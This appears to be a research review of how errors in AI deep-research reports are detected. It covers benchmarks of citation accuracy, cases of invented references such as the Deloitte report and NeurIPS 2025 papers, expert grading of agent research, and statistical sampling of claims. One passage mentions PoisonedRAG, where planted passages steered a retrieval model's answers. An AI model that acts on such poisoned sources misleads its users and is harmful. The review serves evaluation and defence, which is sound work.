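| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 | $348 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 5 | 77.9% | $0.30 | $90 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 10 | 76.3% | $0.21 | $63 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 | $54 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 | $186 |

The costs use prices from December 2025. Even the most expensive option costs less than a tenth as much as the experts. But at its most accurate setting with GPT-4.1, the agent wrongly rejects about 12% of supported claims, which would mean about 45 false alarms in a report with 380 supported claims. About one in seven of the claims it accepts is unsupported.

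These scores may overstate the agent's performance, because each of its challenges that a specialist accepted in round 2 or 3 brought the benchmark closer to the agent's own judgements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to an agent's habits, and they plan to have experts re-check it once the updates exceed 5% of the labels.

Results on other teams' datasets avoid that problem. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and with 82.0% of a sample from Factcheck-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. It agreed with only 55% of a sample from ExpertQA. The team then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that many of the original labels were wrong or could not be settled, which raised the estimates to 94.7% for SciFact and 93.0% for Factcheck-Bench. On ExpertQA, experts who saw neither label agreed with DeepFact-Eval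 in 28 of 30 cases.

The ExpertQA result is striking, but the higher estimates favor the agent. Reviewing only its disagreements with the dataset can only improve its score, because errors it shares with the dataset are never checked. The SciFact estimate also extrapolates from ten disputes that the experts could resolve, and they resolved four in the agent's favor. However, an agent built on a current model would probably do better, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are both from 2025.

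### Whether readers open the sources

Ordinary readers often don't look for evidence, as the DeepFact specialists were paid to do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study that recorded how often people hovered over a chatbot's references or clicked on them. Both rates stayed below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT's users were the most active, with rates of about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People still mostly gave high satisfaction scores, even to a system with less accurate references.

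In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool, but that figure includes anyone who checked even one answer. Some participants accepted responses without checking them although the tools were available, and others kept relying on the chatbot even as they consulted other sources.

Peer reviewers describe similar habits. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a submission of containing a fake reference. The sample is small, and people may not describe their own habits accurately, though these reviewers had little reason to exaggerate how little they check.

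Readers who check citations seem to draw sensible conclusions. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which some answers had randomly chosen citations. When participants checked these citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73, a difference well within chance), though the comparison included only 193 cases. Across the experiment, people who checked citations also gave lower trust ratings, but it is unclear whether checking lowered their trust or doubt led them to check.

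Together with DeepFact, these studies suggest that errors go undetected both because most readers never open the source and because specialists who examine the evidence still miss a good share of them. Linking every sentence to its source would help with neither problem unless readers followed the links.

### What to put beside a claim

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for people who want to check a language model's answers. The model had extracted answers to five questions, such as where a study took place and what it found, from each of three popular articles about threatened species. The team prepared a plausible false version of every answer and used these versions for about 30% of the answers participants saw. It randomly assigned each participant to one aid: the full article, the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer,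 or a language model's explanation.

People with the three paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the answers about as well. People with the explanations were also fast, but they accepted more of the answers and caught fewer of the false ones. This over-reliance may have been worse for complex answers, though the evidence is preliminary. Irons and colleagues suggest sending people to the full source for complex checks.

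This seems to conflict with DeepFact, where an agent's written reasons made people more accurate, but differences between the two designs could explain it. Irons and colleagues told their model to justify the answer, right or wrong, so participants usually read a defence of the text they were checking, although the model sometimes argued against a false answer instead. The DeepFact agents argued against a label that the specialist had already reached independently. The specialists also knew the field and could see a rival set of reasons. If those differences matter, a pipeline's explanations of its own claims would be of little help to the transport department, which would do better with a separate agent that argues against them. Neither study tested this directly.

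The result for matching paragraphs and an experiment in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) both agree with Fok and Weld's argument that help is useful when it lets a person verify the answer. In the experiment, showing search results helped people detect a model's hallucinations but also lowered their opinion of the model. The paper describes this as a dilemma for developers, whose product looks worse once users can see its mistakes.

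The layout of the evidence also matters. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that breaks a scholarly answer into claims and pairs them with evidence on cards. Most participants saw why this could be useful, and one said that language models often make mistakes by removing context. But many found the cards too rigid for how they wanted to check claims, which is a practical obstacle to replacing reading with a list of matched quotations.

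### Length and fatigue

Reviewers may also tire over a long report. In the DeepFact pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and did worse as the session went on. They were also slower and made more errors when a report was even slightly outside their specialism, as when a specialist in training language models with reinforcement learning checked a report about systems that retrieve documents. Second annotators from a neighbouring specialism often deferred to the first, so adding them raised agreement without necessarily raising accuracy. These are pilot observations, and Huang and colleagues give no figures for how quickly performance fell.

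Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, measured the effect of length, though on very short texts. They showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with a model's analysis and conclusion, and asked whether the model was right. In seven of the problems, they had changed the conclusion to a wrong one and left the reasoning before it intact. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when the text was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. When the model was right, they agreed with it 71% to 81% of the time.

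The low detection rates are consistent with DeepFact, since people were much better at accepting sound text than at rejecting faulty text. The pattern by length is less certain because the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so each figure is based on only a few problems, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The longest text had 150 words, about as many as six sentences of the transport department's report, so the study can't show what happens over 300 claims. Neither Friedman and colleagues nor the DeepFact team varied how much time people had, so neither study shows how much worse a reviewer would do under a tight deadline.

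## Benchmarks of whether cited sources exist and support the text

Specialists who need 20 minutes to check each claim can't check tens of thousands of them, so citation benchmarks use a judge model instead. These benchmarks provide much of the published evidence on whether readers can rely on the links in a deep research report. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, most links open a page, but estimates of how often the page supports the claim range from 24% to 94%, partly because systems differ and partly because the benchmarks count different things.

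### One claim on its way through a benchmark

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, introduced an automatic procedure called FACT. Applied to the transport department's report, it would work like this:

1. A judge model lists every statement that has a citation, together with the cited address. One pair consists of the sentence "Lowering the limit to 30 km/h cut pedestrian injuries in Lindhaven by about a quarter" and the address of the town's 2021 evaluation.
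2. The judge merges duplicates. If the report repeats the finding with the same link, the two statements count once.
3. A program fetches the text of the cited page.
4. The judge compares the statement with the page and answers "support" or "not support".
5. The benchmark adds up the answers for each system.

The Lindhaven pair should fail, because the evaluation also reports the 15% fall on streets that kept the old limit. A judge that checks only for a matching number will find the 24% and accept the claim.

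Researchers therefore need to compare the judge's answers with human labels on a subset of the pairs. The human comparison in the main text of *DeepResearch Bench* covers the overall quality of the reports, so it doesn't show how often the judge correctly decides whether a source supports the text.

### Accuracy and coverage

Two ratios describe the citations in a report:

citation accuracy = supported pairs ÷ pairs checked

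coverage = claims with a citation ÷ all checkable claims

Suppose 200 of the department's 300 claims have one citation each, and the cited page supports the claim in 160 cases. Citation accuracy is 80% and coverage is 67%, but only 53% of the claims have a source that supports them. If another report cited sources for only 40 of its 300 claims, and 38 of those sources supported the claims, its citation accuracy would be 95%, but 260 claims would have no source.

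In tests by Du and colleagues, Google's deep research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report with a citation accuracy of 81%, which implies roughly 25 unsupported citations per report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search reached 94% accuracy but had fewer than 10 supported citations per report.

An agent that rarely cites sources can still get its facts right. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source agents. Two had citation scores near zero, mainly because they rarely attributed a claim to a specific source, but one of these two had the highest factuality score.

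### Dead and invented addresses

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested only whether cited web addresses work, using reports that ten systems wrote for DeepResearch Bench. The paper's table gives 23,269 addresses for these reports, but its abstract gives 53,090, which may include systems that were later excluded. A program requested each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Dead addresses counted as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

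Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited web addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% were counted as invented. The team also collected 168,021 addresses from answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave to experts' questions. About 8% of these were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In Claude's answers about healthcare, the rate was 17%.

The label "invented" is an inference, because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented once it disappears. This error raises the rates, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds.

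They also report that deep research agents invent addresses at a higher rate than models with ordinary search, 10.7% against 4.8%. The difference comes from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models.

Dead links are fairly easy to remove. When the team gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model, with GPT-5.1 dropping from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it, but a check with a real browser suggested that most of those pages exist. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

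References without a link remain a problem in some fields. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 24,518 responses. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 gives references that are easier to verify when its reasoning effort is set higher.

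### From a working link to a supporting page

DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. On FACT, the four deep research agents of spring 2025 had citation accuracies from 78% (OpenAI) to 90% (Perplexity). Across all 16 systems, including ordinary models with search, the range was 39% to 94%.

A year later, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, reported much lower figures for newer models. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models and checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence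 that the page supports the claim.

The share of claims supported by their cited sources also fell as agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which seems plausible, but their rule for matching links to sentences could account for some of it. Their program assigns a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If longer searches produce longer passages, the judge will check more sentences against a page that the agent did not cite for them.

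Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, looked at the logs as well as the reports. They ran two research frameworks on DeepResearch Bench tasks and had GPT-5 label the errors:

| Out of 100 runs | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Report makes claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support | 25 | 80 |
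| Report drifts away from the question | 51 | 7 |
| No error of the kinds studied | 44 | 13 |
| FACT score | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The two frameworks' FACT scores are close, although the judge found unsupported synthesis in more than three times as many of one framework's runs as of the other's. FACT can't detect drift, because a sentence that answers the wrong question may still cite a source that fully supports it. The comparison between the frameworks needs some caution because GPT-5 judged both, and one ran on GPT-5 while the other ran on a competitor's model.

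### DRACO and scoring by rubric

*DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks that Perplexity based on requests from Perplexity users. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Neither score measures citation accuracy in the sense used above.

Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each task. On average, about 20 of these are facts that the report should state correctly, and about five concern citing primary sources, such as a company's official filings. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score weights them by importance. A report loses points for leaving out a listed fact, and it can contain false statements that no criterion covers, so a factual accuracy of 68% doesn't mean that 32% of the report's statements are false.

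Scores depend heavily on the weights and the judge. Without weights, the best system met 75% of the citation criteria instead of 65%. Its overall score was 50% with GPT-5.2 as judge, 71% with Gemini 3 Pro and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top places were the same across judges, but Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 agent swapped places lower down, although *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable.

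Perplexity's own product came first. The choice of tasks probably didn't favour it, because the company drew them from requests where users had been unhappy with its answers, and it sent tasks back for revision if its product scored above 90%. An independent test would still be more convincing.

### Results for models from the second half of 2026

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the most detailed results for recent models. It measures "smoothing", which occurs when a report's conclusion has some support in its sources but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

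For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and a second searches them for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The pipeline groups the quotations by topic, so evidence for and against the same point appears together. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On the Lindhaven evaluation, the first agent would return the 24% and the second should return the 15%, which a judge that only looks for a matching number would miss.

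On 65 questions about AI research, the judge rated 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol as materially overstated (a score of 3 or more), compared with 29% from GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Each percentage is based on more than 400 conclusions.

The judge's scores are far from exact. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge matched one of them 56% of the time. That person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions the judge flagged. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the percentages.

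The agents overstate conclusions partly because they seldom read what they cite. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and relied on search snippets for the rest, with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

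Recent models do very well when asked to quote sources. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5 supplied a quotation that passed the check for 98% of its claims, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for all of its claims. An exact quotation can still mislead, as "fell by 24%" would in the Lindhaven case.

### Why the scores can't be compared directly

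It would be wrong to conclude from a FACT score of 90% in 2025 and a support rate of 48% for GPT-5.4 in 2026 that citations have become worse. The two benchmarks use different questions, judges and ways of assigning links to sentences:

| Benchmark | What it counts | What counts as success | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Statement and link, duplicates merged | The page supports the statement | 39–94% |
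| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence and link, including earlier sentences that share the link | The page supports the facts in the sentence | 24–77% |
| Rao and colleagues | Cited address, in the ten-system test | The address works | 82–95% |
| *DRACO* | Criterion written by experts | The report cites the right kind of source | 42–65% |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Main conclusion | At most slight overstatement | 7–77% |

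Error rates can look much higher when a benchmark counts whole responses instead of individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Wu et al. in which 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. These figures are compatible because, if each statement independently has a 70% chance of being supported, a response with five statements is fully supported only 0.7^5 ≈ 17% of the time.

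Scores also depend on the rule for matching links to claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, GPT-4.1 mini's coverage rose from 48% to 86% on the same 570 claims when the benchmark accepted citations over a wider stretch of text. *DRBench Pro* (2026) adds that a "system" may be a finished research product, a model with built-in search, or a model inside a third-party framework. Scores for the same model in two of these settings partly reflect the setting.

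### Errors that a citation score misses

FACT checks only claims that have a citation. Some uncited claims had a source at an earlier stage. For example, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an orchestrator that paraphrased a cited note and dropped the citation. According to Ding and colleagues, the ReportBench benchmark checks uncited statements separately against the web.

A high score also can't show that a claim is true, because the source supporting it may be wrong or even planted. Ding and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an experiment in which adding a handful of crafted passages to a document collection changed a model's answers about 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues' DeepFact comes closer to measuring truth because its labels allow evidence from outside the report.

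Selective citation can also pass these benchmarks. Suppose the department's agents find seven evaluations and cite only the five that favour lower limits. If the report describes those five correctly, its citation accuracy is 100%. Singha Roy and colleagues search for contrary evidence, but only in documents that the report cites, so their search would also miss the other two evaluations.

These benchmarks usually fetch each cited page again, but the page may have changed since the agents read it. If it was edited, the judge compares the report's sentence with text that no agent saw, and if it was deleted, the judge has nothing to read. Either way, the report may lose a point it deserved. A copy of the page saved in the log would let the judge check the sentence against what the agents read.

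The judge's own errors distort the results in a less obvious way. Let *t* be the true share of supported pairs, *a* the share of these that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported pairs that it wrongly accepts. Then:

measured accuracy = *a* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*)

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, a system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%, and one with a true accuracy of 60% scores 66%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. These error rates are made up, but judges do make both kinds of error. Onweller and colleagues cite AttributionBench, a 2024 test in which a specially trained GPT-3.5 reached only about 80% on a measure that penalises both. Current models are presumably better, though the disagreements over smoothing suggest that some cases have no clear answer even for people.

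### Whether any benchmark audits the whole chain

Ding and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no current benchmark audits a deep research report from the claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, and to the source's reliability. This is true of the benchmarks above. FACT and the tests by Onweller and colleagues stop after the judge compares a claim with a page. DRACO rewards citing primary sources but doesn't systematically check whether they support the sentences that cite them.

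Two later benchmarks come closer. The smoothing study from October 2026 requires its agents to return quotations from the cited documents, so citations can be traced to specific passages. It doesn't assess whether those documents are trustworthy.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark with 360 reports from nine systems, including ChatGPT's deep research mode running on GPT-6. Its criteria for evidence cover the quality of the sources and whether they support the report's claims. When a claim could affect the result, the judge can trigger verification by a second model, which opens the cited page and searches further if necessary.

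This design includes every link in the chain, but CompareDR doesn't audit the chain for a whole report or a random sample of its claims. The judge chooses which claims to verify, and the results count towards a broader evidence score instead of being reported as a separate rate. A transport department couldn't use that score to estimate how many of its 300 claims lack support. Wu and colleagues found that their method matched people's preferences in 69 of 80 pairs of reports, but it could do this even if many of its verdicts on individual citations were wrong.

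## Published reports and papers whose errors passed human review

In 2025, reviewers missed invented references in a report for the Australian government and in papers at a leading AI conference. Nobody has established that a multi-agent pipeline wrote any of these texts. Experts who assessed automated research systems, including multi-agent pipelines, found that the systems' data analysis was mostly sound but their interpretation of the results was often wrong.

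### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check the system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The work cost 440,000 Australian dollars, according to Newsday (2025).

Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law show part of its review. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues", nine of which were broken links in footnotes. But the invented works had no links to test. One was a book about justice in the welfare state that six footnotes attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who had never written it.

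Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the error when he read the report. Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Rudge immediately suspected a hallucination because he had never heard of the book and its title was outside Crawford's field. He alerted the press, and on 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of doubtful references.

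Department staff then checked all the references and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Many had minor faults, such as a wrong year, but about ten were sources that the staff could not find and the journalist had not mentioned. The staff corrected the number of an ombudsman's report in three footnotes but passed the same wrong number as accurate in two others.

Deloitte first assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out a quotation that the report attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order contained neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers. Deloitte eventually corrected its summary of the case, but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

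The corrections also raise doubts about where the report's claims came from. The six footnotes to the invented book had cited several different page ranges. Deloitte proposed replacing all six with the same chapter by Crawford and two colleagues, without page numbers. It also proposed replacing an invented article about social security with a real one by the same scholar about the office of the Information Commissioner. According to NDTV, Rudge observed that the revised report sometimes replaced one invented citation with five or more new ones. The new sources may well support the report's sentences, but it seems unlikely that the sentences were based on them. A reviewer who checked only whether each source exists would not notice this.

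According to letters in a second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, and it complained that Deloitte had not told it what caused the errors. Deloitte agreed to its request to refund the final instalment of 97,587 Australian dollars. The letters mention no agents, and an ordinary chatbot could have handled both the citations and the summary.

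### Invented citations at NeurIPS 2025

At least three reviewers evaluate each paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 invented citations in 51 papers that had passed this review. They work for GPTZero, which sells the tool they used, so they have an interest in finding errors.

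The tool searched the web and academic databases for the references in 4,841 papers. The conference accepted 5,290 papers in total, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that an employee then checked every flagged citation by hand.

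Reviewers could have spotted some of the errors without a database. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several preprint numbers ended in XXXX. The conference had told reviewers to flag hallucinations, but they evidently didn't read these bibliographies closely. This fits the survey in *GhostCite*, in which most reviewers admitted they do not check references thoroughly. Other errors were much harder to see, such as a real title with the wrong authors. At least 13 of the 100 errors were in a single paper.

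The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was not necessarily invalid. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The source would then exist and might support the sentence that cites it, although readers would struggle to find it. This explanation is plausible for references that resemble a real paper, but less so for those that don't resemble any.

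In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found a much higher rate when they used a program to check the references in accepted papers from NeurIPS and three other conferences. The program ignored small discrepancies, such as a wrong year, and counted only works that probably do not exist or whose author lists are substantially wrong. In 2025, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two such references. That is nearly five times GPTZero's rate, even though GPTZero also counted papers with only one. Part of the gap may be because GPTZero published only citations that a person had confirmed, while Russinovich and colleagues counted likely cases.

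Because both teams checked papers in bulk without waiting for complaints, their results give a rough idea of how often this kind of error passes review. The Deloitte case can't show this, since nobody knows how many similar reports contain invented references that no specialist has noticed. The scans don't show how often real references fail to support the text.

One scan by Russinovich and colleagues cost about $0.04 per paper, so a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025 could check all its accepted papers for about $210.

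Little is known about how the authors produced the affected papers. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that around half were probably AI-generated or written with heavy use of AI, but AI-text detectors often make mistakes. Even a correct detection wouldn't show whether the text came from a team of agents or from an author using a chatbot.

### How scientists graded Kosmos

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, is a multi-agent pipeline that works for up to 12 hours on a given dataset and research goal. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches by separate agents, which share their results through a common record. Every statement in the final report links to a paper or to the code of an analysis.

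Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists grade 102 statements from three reports that the team considered representative. The scientists tried to reproduce each result from the dataset or searched the literature for evidence. The team told them not to use the links in the report, so the grades indicate whether the statements are true, but not whether the linked code or papers support them. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages:

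| Type of statement | Graded | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Interpretations made up 19% of the statements and 38% of the errors. There were only 19 interpretations, so the 95% interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 36% to 77%. They were still less accurate than the other statements by more than chance would usually produce, at least if the errors were independent.

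The grading was fairly lenient. A scientist could accept a data analysis whose numbers differed somewhat from their own, or a literature statement that was only partly supported, as long as no part was obviously wrong. In DeepFact, by contrast, a sentence failed if any part of it was faulty. The scientists may also have made mistakes, as the DeepFact specialists did.

Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos often treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and they report that evaluators found its claims too strong. One of the discoveries they present shows how this could happen. Kosmos was investigating how a genetic variant protects against type 2 diabetes, and it used several databases to test whether any of 12 regulatory proteins controlled five nearby genes. One protein, ATF3, passed the usual significance threshold with a p-value of 0.042, based on two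 of the five genes.

About one test in 20 passes that threshold by chance, so one success among many tests is weak evidence unless the p-value already allows for the number of tests. Kosmos nevertheless made ATF3 part of a proposed mechanism. The team found independent evidence that one of the genes matters in diabetes, but the evidence it describes doesn't concern ATF3. A reviewer who reran the analysis would get the same p-value but could still reject the interpretation.

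An average Kosmos report contains 75 to 100 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy, 15 to 21 of them would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that although every claim is traceable, no automated method can reliably judge whether it is accurate, new and important. Finding the valuable results therefore takes a lot of experts' time.

### Agents that repeat an unpublished study

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes shadow evaluations, part of the CRUX project, which were designed to use reviewers who knew the research question unusually well. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer, and writes its own paper. The human authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's paper like a conference submission.

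The team had reason to distrust ordinary peer review. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when changes in the data make a model unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, could delegate work to sub-agents, and had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The 13-million-token log mentioned earlier comes from one of the runs.

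The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the reviewers. But the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the study of changing data, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The other reviewer thought the results depended on choices the agent had made after the fact.

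Kirgis and colleagues examined the agents' code and model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents had also supplied code to reproduce every result. As in the diabetes example, someone who reran this code would have confirmed the numbers but missed the main fault.

The agents did receive warnings. A sub-agent that saw only the paper itself reviewed successive drafts and didn't recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds. It raised several of the objections that the human reviewers later made, including the one about generalising from a few failed signals. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This doesn't prove that the sub-agent could recognise good research, because it saw only bad papers and might have rejected anything.

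Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the first model and its software probably don't fully explain them.

### Which kinds of error come to light

Kosmos and the CRUX agents were both better at analysing data than at drawing conclusions from it. Singha Roy and colleagues similarly found overstated conclusions in deep research reports. A likely reason for this pattern is that faulty code often crashes or produces an odd result, which an agent can notice and fix, while an overstated conclusion doesn't trigger an error message. Neither the Kosmos nor the CRUX assessment graded human-written work in the same way, so they can't show whether agents interpret results worse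 than scientists do.

Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, cite audits that found coding failures, inconsistent numbers and unsupported claims in machine-written papers. They also mention an automated materials laboratory whose claims about new compounds later needed correction or were disputed. According to Ding and colleagues, later scrutiny of that laboratory focused on how it had identified the materials it made. Identifying a material from measurements takes some interpretation, because the same measurement can fit more than one material.

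Invented references dominate the public cases, but they may not be the most common error. They are easy to prove because a database search or an email to the supposed author can settle whether a reference exists. Showing that a conclusion goes beyond the evidence takes someone who knows the subject and has time to study that evidence, and the authors can always dispute the criticism.

Suppose 100 published reports contain an invented reference and 1,000 contain a badly overstated conclusion. If outsiders discover half of the invented references but only 1% of the overstated conclusions, the public will hear about 50 invented references and 10 overstated conclusions. Invented references will then look five times as common as overstated conclusions, although they are a tenth as common.

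## Sampling claims: how many to check and what the result proves

The errors that outsiders happen to notice show that a report has problems, but not how many of its claims are bad. Checking a random sample of claims can give an estimate, in much less time than the 100 hours needed to check all 300 claims in the transport department's report. Financial auditors and survey statisticians worked out most of the method decades ago, and since 2025 researchers have applied parts of it to the output of language models.

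The reviewer starts with a numbered list of every claim and uses a random number generator to choose from it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) did this for numbers that writing agents had put into 40 research drafts. The team drew 300 of the 1,192 numbers before looking at any checker's verdict, and two models recalculated each one from the raw data. Both models found 13 numbers wrong and disagreed about nine more, which puts the error rate between 4% and 7%. But at least one model classified another 85 numbers as settings, conventions or non-claims. Without those 85, the rate would be between 6% and 10%, so the reviewer should decide what counts as a claim before she starts.

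### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share *p* of the claims is bad. One randomly drawn claim is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean sample therefore rules out an error rate of *p* or more, with 95% confidence, when

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For an error rate of 5%, the smallest sufficient sample is 59 claims, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048. For 1%, it is 299 claims.

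This formula allows the same claim to come up twice. A reviewer who never repeats a claim learns slightly more from each check, which matters when the sample is a large part of the report. If 15 of the 300 claims are bad, the probability that *n* different claims are all sound is a product of *n* fractions:

285/300 × 284/299 × 283/298 × …

The product falls below 5% at 54 claims.

| Error rate to rule out | Bad claims in a report of 300 | Clean claims needed, by the simple formula | Clean claims needed from 300 |
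|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| 5% | 15 | 59 | 54 |
| 2% | 6 | 149 | 117 |
| 1% | 3 | 299 | 189 |

At 20 minutes per claim, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 18 hours and ruling out 1% takes 63 hours. Report length hardly affects the work needed to rule out 5%. A report with 600 claims would need a clean sample of 56 claims instead of 54.

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) used a sample of this size on machine-generated text. People who didn't know the automatic verdicts judged 59 items, each from a different paper, and an item counted as invalid if the judge was unsure. Similarly, the UK standard for audit sampling, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), requires financial auditors to treat a selected item as an error if they can't examine it, for example because the paperwork is lost. For the department, that would mean counting a claim as bad if its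 source has disappeared and nothing else supports it.

The 5% limit is a choice. The US standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, suggests that auditors might tolerate a rate of 5% or less when they rely mainly on the sample, and 10% or more when they have other evidence. Those figures are for departures from a company's internal procedures, such as a missing approval, which often do no harm. The department would have to decide how many bad claims it can accept.

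The sampling plan also has to specify in advance what the reviewer will do if the sample contains a bad claim. To allow one bad claim and still rule out an error rate of 5%, she needs to check 83 claims. If she plans 54 checks, finds a bad claim and then extends the sample until the result looks acceptable, she has more than a 5% chance of passing a report she should have failed.

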